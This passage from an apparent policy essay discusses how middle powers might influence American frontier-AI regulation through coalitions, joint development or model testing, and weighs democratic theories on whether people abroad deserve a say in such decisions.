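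China has shown that pressure on supplies can change American policy. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Under a truce that November, China suspended its newest restrictions, and the United States put a one-year hold on a rule that had extended its export controls to many Chinese subsidiaries. But China was defending its own trade, and its economy could absorb a long conflict. The Netherlands would be asking for a rule on American laboratories, and retaliation would hurt it much more.

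### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers are countries with large economies that can't individually match the United States or China, such as Canada, Japan, Britain, South Korea and the larger EU members. In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to work together, warning that countries left out of decisions would be harmed by them. There are several proposals for how middle powers could work together on AI.

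Other countries could regulate together. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 760 million people, more than twice the population of the United States. If they all refused to admit any frontier model that independent evaluators hadn't tested, a developer that refused testing would lose many of its richest customers. The threat works only if the coalition is willing to go without the best models, perhaps for months, while American and Chinese competitors use them. Hospitals and banks that already rely on American models would lobby hard against that.

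Washington could also break up the coalition by offering its members separate deals. Japan, South Korea and Britain have already joined Pax Silica, a group the US government launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. A country that gets better access to chips through such a group risks losing that access if it joins a coalition that annoys Washington.

Middle powers could also build a frontier developer of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that they pool their money, computing power and researchers. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, but Anthropic's recent figures on training compute make the plan look more feasible than it did a year ago. At around $30,000 each, the 32,000 H100 chips for a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about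 $1 billion, which several middle powers could each pay alone.

The harder part would be learning to train as efficiently as Anthropic does, since the company keeps its methods secret and the coalition would have to hire people away from American laboratories. Most of the chips would also be American designs, so the US government could withhold them. The project would make its members more independent, but it wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, and people who want frontier development to slow down might not welcome another developer, however responsible its owners.

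Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a more confrontational plan in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025). A coalition of countries would ban the development of superintelligence among its members, restrict trade in AI hardware and related goods with non-members, and grow until the United States and China had good reason to join. The plan faces all the problems of chip leverage, and it assumes that many governments would accept serious economic losses to prevent a danger that most of them still treat as speculative. A disaster could change that, but by then the coalition might be too late.

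A cheaper option is to become good at testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates leading American models, sometimes before their release, and publishes much of what it finds. It has no legal power to block a model and depends on the companies for early access. But its results give foreign governments and American legislators evidence that doesn't come from the developers. If Putnam is right about how outsiders can strengthen one side of a domestic argument, testing may be one of the more useful ways for a middle power to influence American policy.

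### Should people abroad have a say?

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin asked who should get a vote. Voters can't settle this themselves, because somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that vote. We usually give the vote to people who share a territory, which Goodin thinks makes sense mainly because neighbours' decisions affect each other's interests. If so, the deeper principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and borders are only a rough way of applying it.

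The principle is hard to apply because who is affected by a vote can depend on its result. Suppose voters must decide whether to allow a training run that could end in a worldwide disaster. Kenyans might die if the voters allow it, but nothing happens to them if the voters reject it, in which case they seem to have no claim to a vote. Nobody could list the eligible voters until the result was known. Goodin therefore concludes that everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome should get a vote. He accepts that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

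Many philosophers take that conclusion as a sign of a mistake in the argument. Robert Nozick had already given a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects all four deeply, but none of them should get a vote on whom she marries. Some decisions belong to a person or a group even when others have a lot at stake. A defender of American sovereignty could argue that setting the laws American companies follow at home is a decision of this kind. The comparison is weaker when the decision might kill people who have no say in it, since the woman's right to choose doesn't include a right to endanger her suitors.

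Others accept the principle but reject equal votes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. A Kenyan would then have little say over speed limits in Ohio and much more over a rule meant to prevent a global catastrophe. But someone would have to measure those stakes, and experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is.

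A third group holds that a government owes a say only to people who are "subjected" to it, meaning those it coerces or binds by its laws, rather than to everyone "affected" by its decisions. This would exclude most but not all foreigners from American debates about AI. The November chip rule, for example, restricts which customers a Japanese data center may serve, and Washington threatens consequences if the center disobeys. The narrower principle therefore gives the center's owner a claim but excludes the Kenyan who might die in an accident, although she has far more to lose.

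*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012), by Sarah Song, gives another reason to keep the vote within states. Song argues that democracy needs political equality and solidarity, and that people within states have the institutions and mutual trust to sustain them. An electorate of eight billion people would lack those institutions and that trust. This seems right as a practical matter, but it doesn't justify a state imposing serious risks on people outside it.

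When nobody can hold a vote that includes everyone, Goodin suggests that a country could accept limits on what it may do to outsiders or compensate them for the harm. For frontier AI, limits would mean an international agreement on dangerous training runs, which would face difficulties in the Senate and at the next election. Compensation would mean liability. Congress could let foreign victims of an AI disaster sue the developer in American courts on the same terms as Americans, without needing a treaty or foreign voters. But money is a poor remedy for a catastrophe on the scale that safety advocates fear, because the developer might be unable to pay and the victims might be dead.

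People abroad can already legally comment on American regulations such as the chip rule, publish research, talk to journalists and lobby Congress, though lobbying for a foreign government usually requires registration. But American law bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving money to candidates or super PACs. So although the American owner of an AI company can give $25 million, a British voter who thinks the 2028 election will decide the future of AI can't donate.

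The all-affected principle is inconvenient for Europeans as well. If the AI Act changed how OpenAI trains its models, it would affect Americans, who don't elect the European Parliament. Anyone who uses the principle to argue that Europeans should have a say in American policy should also want Americans to have a say in EU policy.

Foreign voters might not change the result. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in the other six countries also preferred rules aimed at safety, so Americans who press for such rules want what many people abroad want. But people in poorer countries might care more than Americans about affordable access to the models, which the survey didn't measure. And the American colonists weren't persuaded in the 1760s when British politicians told them that Parliament represented their interests even though they couldn't vote for it.
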